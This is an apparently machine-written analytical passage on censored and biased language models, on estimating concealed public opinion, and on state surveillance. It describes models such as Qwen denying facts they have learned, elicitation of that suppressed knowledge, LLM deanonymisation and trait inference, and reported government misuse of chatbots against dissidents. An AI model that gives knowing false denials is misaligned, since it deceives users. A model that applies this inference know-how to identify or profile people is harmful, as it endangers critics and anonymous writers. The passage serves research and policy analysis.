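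Pan and Xu also considered explanations other than deliberate censorship. If one-sided Chinese training text were the main cause, each model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. The models refused more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If the models differed because the Chinese companies had less money or different customers, the Chinese models should also do worse on harmless questions. But on 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between the two groups was much narrower.

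Neither check would be convincing alone. Chinese websites are also missing the most text on sensitive subjects, so ignorance could produce the second result, though it would not easily explain the first. ChatGLM, which refused least, was released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. That fits the idea that the rules made models more restrictive, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate. Pan and Xu say they have not proved that regulation caused the differences.

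A model's censorship can be harder to notice than a blocked web page. Someone who already knows about Liu Xiaobo will recognize a model's false answer about him, but someone who has never heard of him may believe it. Restrictions can also affect ordinary subjects. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

### The same question in two scripts

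American models can also give answers that resemble censored text, even though no Chinese regulator approves them. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) tested this by comparing prompts in Simplified characters, used mostly in mainland China, with prompts in Traditional characters, used mostly in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A prompt can have the same words and grammar in both scripts, which avoids the translation problems that affect comparisons between Chinese and English.

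The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about more than 1,100 subjects sensitive in China and, for comparison, 491 ordinary nouns. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese, for example, ChatGPT wrote about farming, music and festivals, and mentioned some tension with the Han majority. When asked in Traditional Chinese, it described surveillance, camps and genocide.

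The overall results were less clear than that example. On the sensitive subjects, six of the seven models gave more neutral answers in Simplified Chinese. The difference was statistically significant for four of them, but two of those four also differed significantly on the ordinary nouns, where censorship should make no difference. A classifier trained to distinguish Baidu Baike from the Chinese Wikipedia rated the Simplified answers of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and both Gemini models as closer to censored text. It rated the Traditional answers as closer to censored text for both Claude models.

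Most of the models refused more often in Traditional Chinese than in Simplified, the mainland script. If the mainland script brought censorship with it, one would expect the reverse. Ahmed and colleagues treated a significant difference in refusals in either direction as possible evidence of censorship bias, which seems too loose a standard. Their results on neutrality are more persuasive, though the researchers acknowledge that they cannot see the training data and that the two scripts differ in other ways.

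The problem may extend beyond Chinese. Ahmed and colleagues describe a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot followed known Russian restrictions more closely when asked in Russian than in Ukrainian or English.

A model that describes the camps in Traditional characters and the festivals in Simplified has learned about the camps. It may not be dishonest, since it could answer this way without anyone having trained it to deny them. But a reader who knows only Simplified characters gets no hint that the other account exists.

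### Facts that censored models deny

Qwen and DeepSeek are easier to investigate because anyone can download them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test whether Chinese models have learned the facts they deny.

The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 topics, including the Tiananmen protests, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered each question five times. They kept the 100 questions it answered least accurately, while making sure every topic was represented. They used 10 to adjust their methods and the other 90 for the test.

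The researchers also needed a set of correct answers, so they had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, answer every question 20 times, then broke its answers into separate facts. They kept the more than 1,500 facts that appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and passed a check by a Google model. The facts for a question about how people in China remember the Tiananmen protests included candles and the "Goddess of Democracy" statue.

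The researchers chose questions because Qwen answered them badly, so the results can't show how often it gives false answers about politics in general. They also preferred questions that Qwen sometimes answered correctly and sometimes falsely over ones it always refused, because an occasional correct answer is a sign that the model has learned the fact.

Casademunt and colleagues found stronger evidence by further training the models to be honest on subjects unrelated to the censored topics. In ten attempts at each question, the smaller of their two main models revealed 26% of the facts before this training and 73% after it. The training examples contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. A Western model wrote some of the examples, but it is unlikely to have passed on its knowledge, because examples written by the censored models themselves generally worked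 better.

Posing the questions differently also helped. Two such methods greatly improved the answers of three larger models, DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5, which all started with honesty scores below 30 out of 100. Some methods helped even when the added material had little to do with honesty, so the suppression may be fairly shallow. But no method eliminated false answers.

The models were also good at recognising when their own answers were false. When the researchers presented a model's earlier answer as if another model had written it, the model judged whether it was true almost as accurately as GPT-4.1-mini did. Asking a model to confess was less reliable. The smaller model admitted to inaccuracies more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

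The models' judgements of their own answers are the best evidence that the researchers did more than move Qwen from the official account to a foreign one. If Qwen had learned both accounts and treated them as equally good, we would not expect it to mark its official answers as false. Its judgements could still reflect which account is more common in text from around the world. That hardly matters for whether the police arrested someone, but it matters a good deal for why people joined a protest. The researchers also took their "facts" from an American model, whose account of a disputed event may be wrong.

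### Prejudices that survive safety training

Developers also train models not to voice prejudice, and this too can hide the prejudice without removing it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models short texts in African American English and in standard American English, including some pairs with the same meaning. Without mentioning race, they measured how likely each model was to describe the writer with adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They compared the results with the adjectives the same models chose when asked directly about African Americans.

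The comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 shows what training on human feedback changed. Favourability runs from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Favourability of the top adjectives | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| When asked about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| When judging writers by dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The direct answers became much more positive, but the small change in the dialect judgements was not statistically significant. Dialect also affected the models' decisions in imaginary criminal trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said or written. Across the models, the conviction rate was 68.7% for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that filtering and human feedback remove open racism because developers know to look for it, but leave dialect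 prejudice in place because developers don't notice it.

Bai, Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025) by adapting a psychological test. GPT-4 took an existing test of open bias, and on 98% of the questions where a stereotype might lead it to guess, it correctly answered that there was not enough information. In the new test, a model had to assign each word in a list to one of two groups. For example, it had to assign a mix of career and family words to "Ben" or "Julia".

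The score is the share of career words the model gives to Ben plus the share of family words it gives to Julia, minus 1. A model that always followed the stereotype would score 1, and one that ignored it would score about 0. A model that gave Ben six of seven career words and Julia five of seven family words would score 6/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.57.

Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models. GPT-4 once assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", a more extreme pattern than people usually show. Some of this may have nothing to do with race, because writers also use "black" to describe bad moods and bad news. The bias was smaller when the test used African names. But the models also made biased choices in more realistic tasks, such as recommending candidates with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical jobs and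 those with white-sounding names for supervisory jobs. They refused about 20% of these decisions but none of the word lists, perhaps because the lists seemed less sensitive.

Other researchers have since repeated both kinds of test. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found no bias in seven models with direct questions, but found a fairly consistent negative association with word tests in English and Spanish. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) used medical stereotypes and reported an average score of 0.38, with higher scores for some larger models.

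In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on newer models and found that the result can depend on whether a model reasons in writing before it answers. With reasoning, the average score of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which does not reason by default. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed. Reasoning produced no such reduction for good or bad associations that involve no social group. Perhaps reasoning allowed the Claude and OpenAI models to recognise a stereotype test. If so, it may have prevented a biased answer without removing the association.

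Later work has only partly confirmed the dialect results. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found the same prejudice in three newer models, and it generally grew when a model rated the two versions of a tweet together. Contrary to Hofmann and colleagues, they report that naming the dialect often made the bias worse. However, Hofmann and colleagues had named a race, and safety training may teach a model to be careful about African Americans but not about "African-American Vernacular English". That would fit *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which reports that post-trained models fail to register race when the context is ambiguous, which probably leaves their safeguards inactive.

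Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models on judgements about tenants, neighbours and room-mates, and added two Nigerian varieties of English. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin both attracted more negative adjectives than standard American English. But the effects were small, only modestly larger than the differences they found when they replaced the dialect with a trivial preference, such as liking red or blue.

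For Nigerian Pidgin, opposite adjectives such as "loud" and "quiet" sometimes both became more likely, which doesn't look like a coherent stereotype. The models also tended to be more negative about varieties they predicted less well (a correlation of 0.92, but across only four varieties). Unfamiliarity may explain part of the effect, and data filtering may add to that unfamiliarity. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that data filters disproportionately remove African American English, which makes up less than 0.2% of documents in major datasets. Hofmann and colleagues tested other dialects and text they had deliberately garbled, and concluded that unfamiliarity could not explain all of their results.

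A model that praises African Americans when asked directly but marks down writers who use their dialect is inconsistent, but it isn't denying a fact as Qwen does. "Lazy" is not a truth about these writers that the model has learned and is hiding. If the model answered that a writer's dialect never affects its judgements, its answer would be false, though it may lack the information about its own behaviour to give a better one.

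### Why recovered knowledge is not public opinion

The facts that Casademunt and colleagues recovered from censored models were already in the models' training data, because journalists and human rights groups had written down who went to prison and what happened to them. Nobody has written down the private opinions of a billion people, so even if a censored model contains the truth about Tiananmen, it may contain no accurate figure for what Chinese people think.

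In the earlier town example, fear and state publishing made support for the government look like 94% when it was 60%. Suppose a developer trains a model on the town's posts and then teaches it to answer that everyone supports the government. Undoing the second step might bring its answer back to 94%. The model would then be honest about what it had learned, but its answer would still be 34 points too high.

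Even if the uncensored model's answer were 60%, that figure might only come from a published list experiment or foreign commentary, and removing the censorship wouldn't show which source.

The hidden prejudices are no better as a measure of public opinion. According to Hofmann and colleagues, the models' dialect stereotypes were closest to those Americans reported in 1933, and more negative than any that researchers had recorded in people. It is hard to believe that today's public is more prejudiced than people who spoke openly in the 1930s, although some Americans surely hold worse views than they admit. One possible source of the stereotypes is the web's many parodies of African American speech, which a model may learn from whether or not most people share the attitude behind them. Apsel and Jones likewise argue that such associations can reflect which words occur together in text without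 amounting to a belief.

A model's refusals are better evidence about its developer than about the public. DeepSeek's refusals show roughly where the company thinks the limits are, but they don't show how widespread anger about a subject is, because a subject can be forbidden when most people are angry about it or when only a few are.

### When a refusal can be honest

Developers have good reasons to train models not to voice prejudice. A model that helps a landlord choose tenants should not repeat every stereotype in its training text for the sake of honesty. Insults are seldom informative, and people who read a confident generalisation about an ethnic group may mistake it for a finding. Bai and colleagues compare this training with the way societies teach egalitarian principles, which can suppress open bigotry even if some biased associations remain.

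Post-training a model not to express prejudice becomes a problem when it also stops the model from reporting other people's prejudice. A model can report a survey result such as "Many respondents said they would not want an immigrant as a neighbour" without endorsing the view. If it is discouraged from doing so, it will make a population sound more tolerant than it is. This may partly explain why simulated survey respondents tend to give socially approved answers.

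A model can refuse to answer and still be honest if it is open about refusing. If it replies "I'm not able to discuss this subject", the user learns that an answer may exist and that they should look elsewhere. Naming the restriction, if the model can, is better still. Replying "I have no information about that" misleads the user if the model does have the information. Honesty here depends little on how strict the developer's rules are, since a model could refuse every question about politics without misleading anyone.

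A company may not be free to disclose, in its model's answers, which subjects it has made the model avoid. China's rules forbid content that harms the nation's image, and such a disclosure could be seen as doing so. This may explain why a company would prefer a vague apology, though the apology still leaves the user uninformed.

Developers might also reasonably tell a model not to guess at hidden opinion. No study has compared models' estimates with a list experiment, so "there is no reliable way for me to estimate this" would often be true. The model should still report the surveys that do exist.

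### What an honest answer would contain

If someone asks a model what people in China really think of their government, it could give several short answers, most of them inadequate in different ways.

| Answer | Problem |
|---|---|
| "More than 90% support it." | Reports stated opinion as if it were private opinion |
| "Most people secretly oppose it." | Goes beyond the evidence |
| "I have no information about that." | False if the model has learned the survey results |
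| "I can't discuss Chinese politics." | Honest, but doesn't help |

A good answer would begin with its sources. For China, it would give the direct survey figures of above 90% and the 2020 list-experiment estimates of 50 to 70%, and note that the 2020 respondents took part online. Users could then check the figures, which matters because models sometimes invent them.

The answer would then explain how likely people were to falsify their opinions, and in which direction. It should include both the possibility that fear inflates the figures, even in list experiments, and the possibility that undercounting makes the list estimates too low. Including only one would slant the answer, towards hidden dissent if that one were fear and away from it if it were undercounting.

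A model's estimate should show its uncertainty. "Somewhere between half and nine-tenths" is a wide range, but it is more honest than "about 73%", and the user can still learn from it that majority support is plausible and near-unanimity is doubtful. If the model has no survey and is inferring an opinion from complaints or jokes, it should label the figure a guess and note that the people who wrote the complaints may be unusual. It should also disclose any restriction that keeps it from answering fully.

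A model's explanation of where its estimate came from is not enough to show that the answer is honest, given how poorly the smaller Qwen model did when asked to confess. Outside checks are more useful. A researcher can look up the cited surveys and ask the same question in Chinese and English, or in Simplified and Traditional characters. Since the surveys are the same in every language, a model whose estimate rises by 20 points when the script changes is drawing on something other than the evidence it cites.

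## Who could use such readings, and the surveillance risk

The danger of estimating hidden opinion depends on who has the estimate and on whether it describes a country, a small group or one named person. If the estimate is wrong, a researcher has to correct an article, but a police force may question or detain people because of it.

### Countries, groups and individuals

An estimate that 40% of adults privately oppose their government does not identify any of them. If the government believes the estimate, it might lower the price of bread or hire more riot police, but neither response singles out anyone for their opinions.

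Police can use an estimate for a small group to decide which places to target. If they believe that 70% of the 200 people in a village oppose the government, they can close its meeting hall or stop its buses without finding out who the 140 opponents are. This also harms the other 60 residents. A person can lose their job, passport or freedom because of an estimate about them individually.

Estimates tend to become less reliable as the target gets smaller, so inferring one person's opinions, the most harmful use, is also the most prone to error. Mistakes about individuals can cancel out in a national total, but not in an estimate about one person.

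A model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, are a poor source of information about private individuals. A model may have memorised some passages, but *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) points out that this risk is limited to text in the training data. If asked what a particular nurse in Chengdu thinks of the Party, a model can usually only guess from what it has learned about nurses and Chengdu. But if the police paste the nurse's posts into the prompt, the same model can draw conclusions about her, even if she wrote them after the model was trained.

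Chat logs may reveal more than posts, because people ask chatbots about debts, illnesses and legal trouble that they would never mention in public. A company may also be able to link each conversation to a phone number or a bank card. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, China's rules for generative AI services include identity verification. A state looking for individual critics would gain much more from a chatbot's logs than from a copy of the model.

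### What people's writing gives away

Staab and colleagues tested how much a model can infer about a writer. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles, read them, and recorded what they could about eight traits, including age, income, location and place of birth. They then had nine models infer the same traits.

In one example, which the researchers invented to protect real users, someone complains about always getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 correctly inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. Across all the traits tested, its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, ranging from 63% for income to 98% for sex. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time.

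The researchers had no independent record of who these people were, so the 85.5% measures agreement with careful human readers. They also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and kept only the labels they were fairly sure of. That left 1,066 labels out of a possible 4,160, so most profiles gave no firm evidence about most of the eight traits, which did not include political opinion.

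*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could infer people's political alignment from their posts. It used posts by Debate.org users who called themselves Republicans or Democrats, and by Reddit users whose comments were popular in a forum for one party's supporters. Success was measured with an F1 score, which counts both false identifications and missed ones; random guessing would score about 0.5. Using only posts on non-political subjects, and relying on its most confident guesses, GPT-4o scored 0.69 on Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit. Posts about religion revealed more about users' politics than posts about sport or music. Names that have become politically charged in the United States, such as Taylor Swift and Tesla, also made the models more confident.

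The study shows that a model can often infer an openly held opinion from unrelated writing, but not that it can detect concealed dissent. The researchers could check the guesses only because the users had declared their party or shown it in a partisan forum. The samples were also split almost evenly between the parties and left out everyone who belonged to neither. People who conceal their politics out of fear may also avoid words that would reveal their views, and in many countries taste in music has little to do with politics.

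The police can do little with a guess about an anonymous account until they know who runs it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to the agent, which could search the web. It correctly identified 226 people, named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise gave no answer. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

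Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who openly link an account to their real name are probably easier to find than careful people. But their agent also identified nine of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted to protect them, though the researchers had to judge those matches themselves. A skilled investigator could have followed the same clues but would have needed hours for each person, and many people who post under a pseudonym have been safe mainly because nobody thought it was worth spending that long to identify them.

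### What governments have tried to build

In March 2025, TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* described a leaked collection of 133,000 examples used with a language model that flags sensitive content. The examples included a complaint about rural poverty and a plea for help against police officers extorting money from business owners. The researcher Xiao Qiang, who examined the data, told TechCrunch it was "clear evidence" that the Chinese government or its affiliates want to use language models this way. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025) reports that the system has 38 categories, including culture and sport, and seems mainly intended to classify content about public opinion.

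The leak is good evidence that someone built such a system and that it covers everyday grievances as well as famous taboos. Nobody has established exactly where the data came from. The examples do not show how accurate the system is, and a program that classifies posts does not necessarily keep a record of each writer.

OpenAI has reported several cases in which people apparently working for the Chinese authorities, or selling to them, used ChatGPT to design monitoring tools. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes accounts that wrote sales pitches for a "Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the tool searched foreign social media for calls to join protests about human rights in China and sent reports to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. According to the code, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 would do the analysis. OpenAI could not confirm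 the claims or find out whether anyone had used the tool, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes two more plans. One user asked ChatGPT for project plans for a social media "probe" to look for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another asked for a proposal for a system to compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. The second plan combines the small-group and individual uses, because the police would start with an ethnic group and then pick out travellers. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring. OpenAI thinks these were individuals using its product rather than institutions adopting it.

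OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a later case involving both national mood and individuals. ChatGPT accounts used the vocabulary of China's public security system and asked for assessments of the risk public opinion posed after protests, school bullying and incidents involving the police. They also asked for a concept for a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send warnings. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing and managing data, but not on collecting it. OpenAI could not determine which institution the users worked for.

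These cases are mostly evidence of demand, but a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has evidence of use. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), the report describes the Chinese government using Claude to analyse social media data, rate how politically sensitive posts were and choose possible targets for "control". "Control" could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring of a person's movements and messages. A religious affairs intelligence office had replaced many teams of analysts with a single office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

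The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) says the cases date from December 2025 to August 2026 and that Anthropic banned the accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) warns that the company selected the most notable cases, so they do not show how common such use is. A large number of investigations also does not show how many of them were right. A company sees only what happens on its own service, so it knows little about a police force that runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

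That kind of use probably already exists. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose status reports mentioned locally run Chinese models, hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The work was mainly harassment. In one operation, staff said they had spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for a living dissident, and a 2023 news report describes messages that match. The case suggests what may happen to people the police identify, though it is not evidence that the police can read hidden opinion.

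### Looking for a rare opinion

In a population of a million in which 1% are dissidents, a tool that correctly classifies 90% of dissidents and 90% of everyone else would flag 9,000 of the 10,000 dissidents. It would also flag 99,000 of the other 990,000 people, so only one in 12 of the people flagged would be a dissident.

If *p* is the share of dissidents in the population, *t* the share of dissidents the tool flags and *f* the share of other people it flags, then the share of flagged people who are dissidents is

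*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, even a small *f* produces more false alarms than correct flags. The police can reduce *f* by raising the score at which the tool flags someone, but this also lowers *t*. The second row of this table uses the low threshold from the example above, and the other rows show how the numbers might change with the threshold.

| Threshold | Dissidents flagged | Others flagged | Flagged people who are dissidents |
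|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 9,800 | 297,000 | 3% |
| Low | 9,000 | 99,000 | 8% |
| High | 5,000 | 9,900 | 34% |
| Very high | 2,000 | 990 | 67% |

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the political scientists Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. With a low threshold, the state harasses loyal citizens, who learn that obedience does not keep them safe. With a high threshold, it misses most of its opponents and may believe that the country is calm. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to alternate between the two, tightening before a sensitive date and loosening after a backlash. They think more computing power would not help much, because dissidents are rare and people change their behaviour once they know what the state is looking for.

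The main example is less convincing than the arithmetic. During the pandemic, Chinese phones displayed a health code, and a red one could confine a person to their home. Some people got red codes by mistake, and anger at the restrictions contributed to the protests of November 2022. But the codes were supposed to detect infection, not dissent, and people were also angry about the lockdowns. In Henan province, officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. A more accurate tool would not have prevented that deliberate abuse.

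The calculation also depends on what counts as a dissident. Organisers of protests are rare, but people who privately oppose a government may not be. If 40% of the million are opponents, the same tool flags 360,000 of them and 60,000 others, so it is right about six in seven of the people it flags. The police then have a fairly accurate list, but with 420,000 names it is of little use for choosing whom to arrest.

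Some searches can work even when the targets are rare. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method for unmasking accounts could identify 9% of the people who can be matched, with 90% of its answers correct, even if only one account in 10,000 has a match. The method does this by giving no answer in most cases. Among a million accounts, about 100 would have a match, and the tool would find nine of them. To keep 90% of its answers correct, it could make only one mistake across all million accounts. The test included 5,000 accounts without a match, too few to measure such a low error rate. An investigator can also often check a proposed identity against other records, whereas no record would establish what a silent person thinks.

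### Rulers who accept false accusations

A ruler may not mind the 99,000 mistakes, because most of the harm falls on the people on the list, who have few ways to complain in a dictatorship. If the police warn people who are flagged instead of imprisoning them, the state can act against many people. It may even welcome some mistakes, because they make everyone more careful.

Punishing the innocent weakens the incentive to obey, but perhaps not by much. In the example, dissent raises a person's chance of being flagged from 10% to 90%, so people still have a strong reason not to dissent. The incentive would disappear only if the tool flagged loyal people nearly as often as dissidents.

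Staff time may limit the police more than public anger does. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how AI tools make the first scan in Chinese censorship and human reviewers decide the ambiguous cases. An office that could investigate 3,000 people a month would need three years to get through the 108,000 names in the example. If AI also carries out the investigations, as it apparently did in the religious affairs office, the police could get through a long and mostly wrong list much faster, which could make a bad tool more dangerous.

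Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI helps a state recognise people it already suspects, but argue that a ruler who searches a whole population for unknown opponents cannot avoid large errors. This seems right, but the errors may not stop the ruler from using the tool. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Mei, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, warns that China's growing use of AI in policing might create new vulnerabilities as it tries to remove old ones.

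### If citizens can read the estimate too

In Kuran's model, people decide whether to openly support the opposition based partly on how many others they expect to do the same. An estimate of private opinion can change that expectation, and so change what people do.

In a hypothetical office of ten people, six privately oppose the government. Ana would speak up if she expected at least one other person to do so. Ben would need to expect two others, Chen and Dina three each, Emil four and Farah five. At first, they each expect nobody else to speak up, so nobody does. Then they read an estimate that six people in an office like theirs oppose the government. If they each assume that half of those people will speak up, they expect three.

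That is enough for Ana, Ben, Chen and Dina to speak. Emil sees four people speaking and joins them, and Farah joins when she sees five. Nobody's private opinion has changed. If the estimate had been two opponents, they would have expected only one person to speak. Ana would have spoken first, found herself alone and probably gone quiet again.

A small change in one person's threshold can determine how far the cascade spreads. If Emil needed six others instead of four, it would stop at four people, because Farah would never see five. Even a perfect estimate of private opposition would not reveal these thresholds, so a ruler could not use it to tell whether a revolt was coming.

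Even a wrong estimate can lead people to speak up. If the model had wrongly counted Emil and Farah as opponents, the other four would still have spoken up. A ruler therefore has a reason to keep an unfavourable reading private and publish a flattering one. A popular ruler would benefit from publishing an honest estimate, but citizens could not easily tell it from a false one.

Keeping a reading secret is harder when anyone can download a model and ask it the same question. But a cascade depends on people believing that others have seen the estimate and will act on it. Ten colleagues who each consult a model at home, without telling each other, may all still expect to act alone. They would also have good reason to doubt the answer, since nobody has tested such estimates against private opinion. A leaked government poll or a large visible crowd would probably persuade more people than a chatbot.

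### Fear of being read

People who learn that the state analyses their writing may write less, whether or not the analysis works. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know when a guard is watching. A government that exaggerates what its AI can do gets some obedience without monitoring anyone. Anastasopoulos and Lian think the bluff fails once people see the system make obvious mistakes. That is plausible, but such mistakes could also frighten people who had thought they were safe because they had done nothing wrong.

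This chilling effect also makes the reading less accurate, through Yang's authoritarian data problem. If critics stop posting after newspapers report that the police are using a language model, an official who sees only the totals might conclude that the public has become more content.

Fear of surveillance could also deter questions that have nothing to do with politics. Someone who believes that the police read chatbot logs may not ask about a sexually transmitted disease, a violent husband or an unpaid tax bill. They would miss useful advice even if no official ever read the logs.

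Warning the public about surveillance can add to the fear of it. Lermen and colleagues list this among the possible harms of AI that identifies the people behind pseudonymous accounts, but they decided to publish because the necessary tools were already widely available. People need to know that a pseudonym offers weak protection and how often the tools are wrong, because a warning that makes the tools sound infallible helps the governments that use them.

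### Campaigns and other peaceful uses

Most people who want to know what the public privately thinks are not trying to punish anyone. A health ministry might want to know whether parents who say they trust a vaccine have unspoken doubts. An aid agency could look for problems that villagers are too polite to mention. Both could treat a model's answer as a suggestion and check it by talking to people.

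Political campaigns already use simulated voters. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Yale researcher Claudio Novelli describes rules for when a party should use a simulated focus group. It should not use one to learn how people feel about an issue, because a simulation lacks the silences and embarrassment that reveal so much in a real group. Testing a message is more acceptable if the stakes are low. A party might safely use a simulation for brainstorming, but not to decide whether to enter an alliance.

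Novelli also compares three kinds of simulation. A chatbot that invents a voter is the least reliable, partly because it produces average people and misses the unusual ones who influence others. A "digital twin" built from one real person's information may be more accurate, but raises more legal problems. Novelli prefers an artificial population that matches the real one statistically without copying anyone in it. This avoids much of the danger to individuals, but not the errors in simulated opinion.

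A wrong estimate from a language model can do harm even without surveillance. A party that wrongly believes its voters secretly dislike immigrants might adopt a harsher immigration policy to please those voters. A foreign government that wrongly believes most people in a dictatorship are ready to rebel might encourage an uprising that few people join. A ruler who wrongly believes the public is content might ignore a shortage until it causes a riot. Each of these mistakes would harm people who never gave the model any information.

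Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, worries about what happens when leaders mistake artificial opinion for the public's and repeat it to the public. If politicians and newspapers keep saying that most people privately support a policy, some opponents may keep quiet. The next ordinary poll could show more stated support, which would seem to confirm the model's estimate even if no one had changed their mind.

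### Which safeguards would help?

Limiting how long companies keep chat logs reduces what a state can seize. Someone who has used a chatbot once a week for three years has left about 156 conversations. If the company deletes each one after 30 days, only four or five remain at any time. The limit must also cover what the company has inferred about the user, because deleting the conversations achieves little if a label such as "critical of the government" stays on the account. Deletion also offers no protection if the police copy each conversation as it happens.

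Removing names from a text is not enough to protect its writer. When Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to remove places, dates, ages and similar details from the Reddit comments in their study, GPT-4 still guessed the writer's location correctly about 55% of the time, down from 86%. A malicious chatbot could also steer a conversation to draw out personal details. In the team's simulated test, such a chatbot correctly guessed an artificial user's age, sex or location 59% of the time, although the users had instructions not to reveal them.

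Minimum group sizes help when an organisation publishes estimates based on real people's writing. If it reports no group smaller than 100, readers cannot look up the opinions of a family or a small office. But they may be able to work out one person's opinion by comparing two larger groups. If 40 people in a department of 101 are critical of the government, and 39 are critical when the director is excluded, the director must be a critic. The organisation therefore has to limit reporting on overlapping groups or add small random errors to its figures. A minimum size also fails when everyone in a group holds the same view, and it does not prevent collective punishment of a village of 200.

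The rule has a different weakness for simulated respondents, because a user can ask a model about a very specific persona, such as the only female dentist in a small town, even if the model has learned nothing about her. The answer is a guess based on other people, but an official may treat it as evidence about her. A provider could refuse such requests, though recognising all of them would be difficult.

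Published error rates would make it harder to oversell a tool, provided they include the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly. In the earlier example, a seller could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy even though 92% of the people flagged were not dissidents. A useful report would give both figures, state how common dissent was assumed to be, and show whether the tool makes more mistakes about minorities. But nobody has a reliable list of who holds hidden opinions to check the tool against. A police force that counted confessions or arrests as correct answers would partly be measuring its own behaviour.

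AI companies can watch for misuse, and websites can limit how much data a program may collect at once. Lermen and colleagues consider these measures worthwhile but doubt that companies can block attempts to identify anonymous people, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching. In tests by Staab and colleagues, models refused between 0% and 11% of requests to infer personal traits, depending on the company. Those models date from 2023, and newer ones may refuse more often. A police force can avoid a company's monitoring by running a model on its own computers.

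These rules work best where courts can enforce them against the government. In a dictatorship, the state may be the one demanding the logs, and it can exempt itself from any rule about group sizes or error rates. The safest protection in that case is for companies never to have the information, for example because messages are encrypted or because a chatbot runs entirely on its user's device. If anyone can download a model, dissidents can use it without sending their questions to a company, but the police can also use it without a company noticing.
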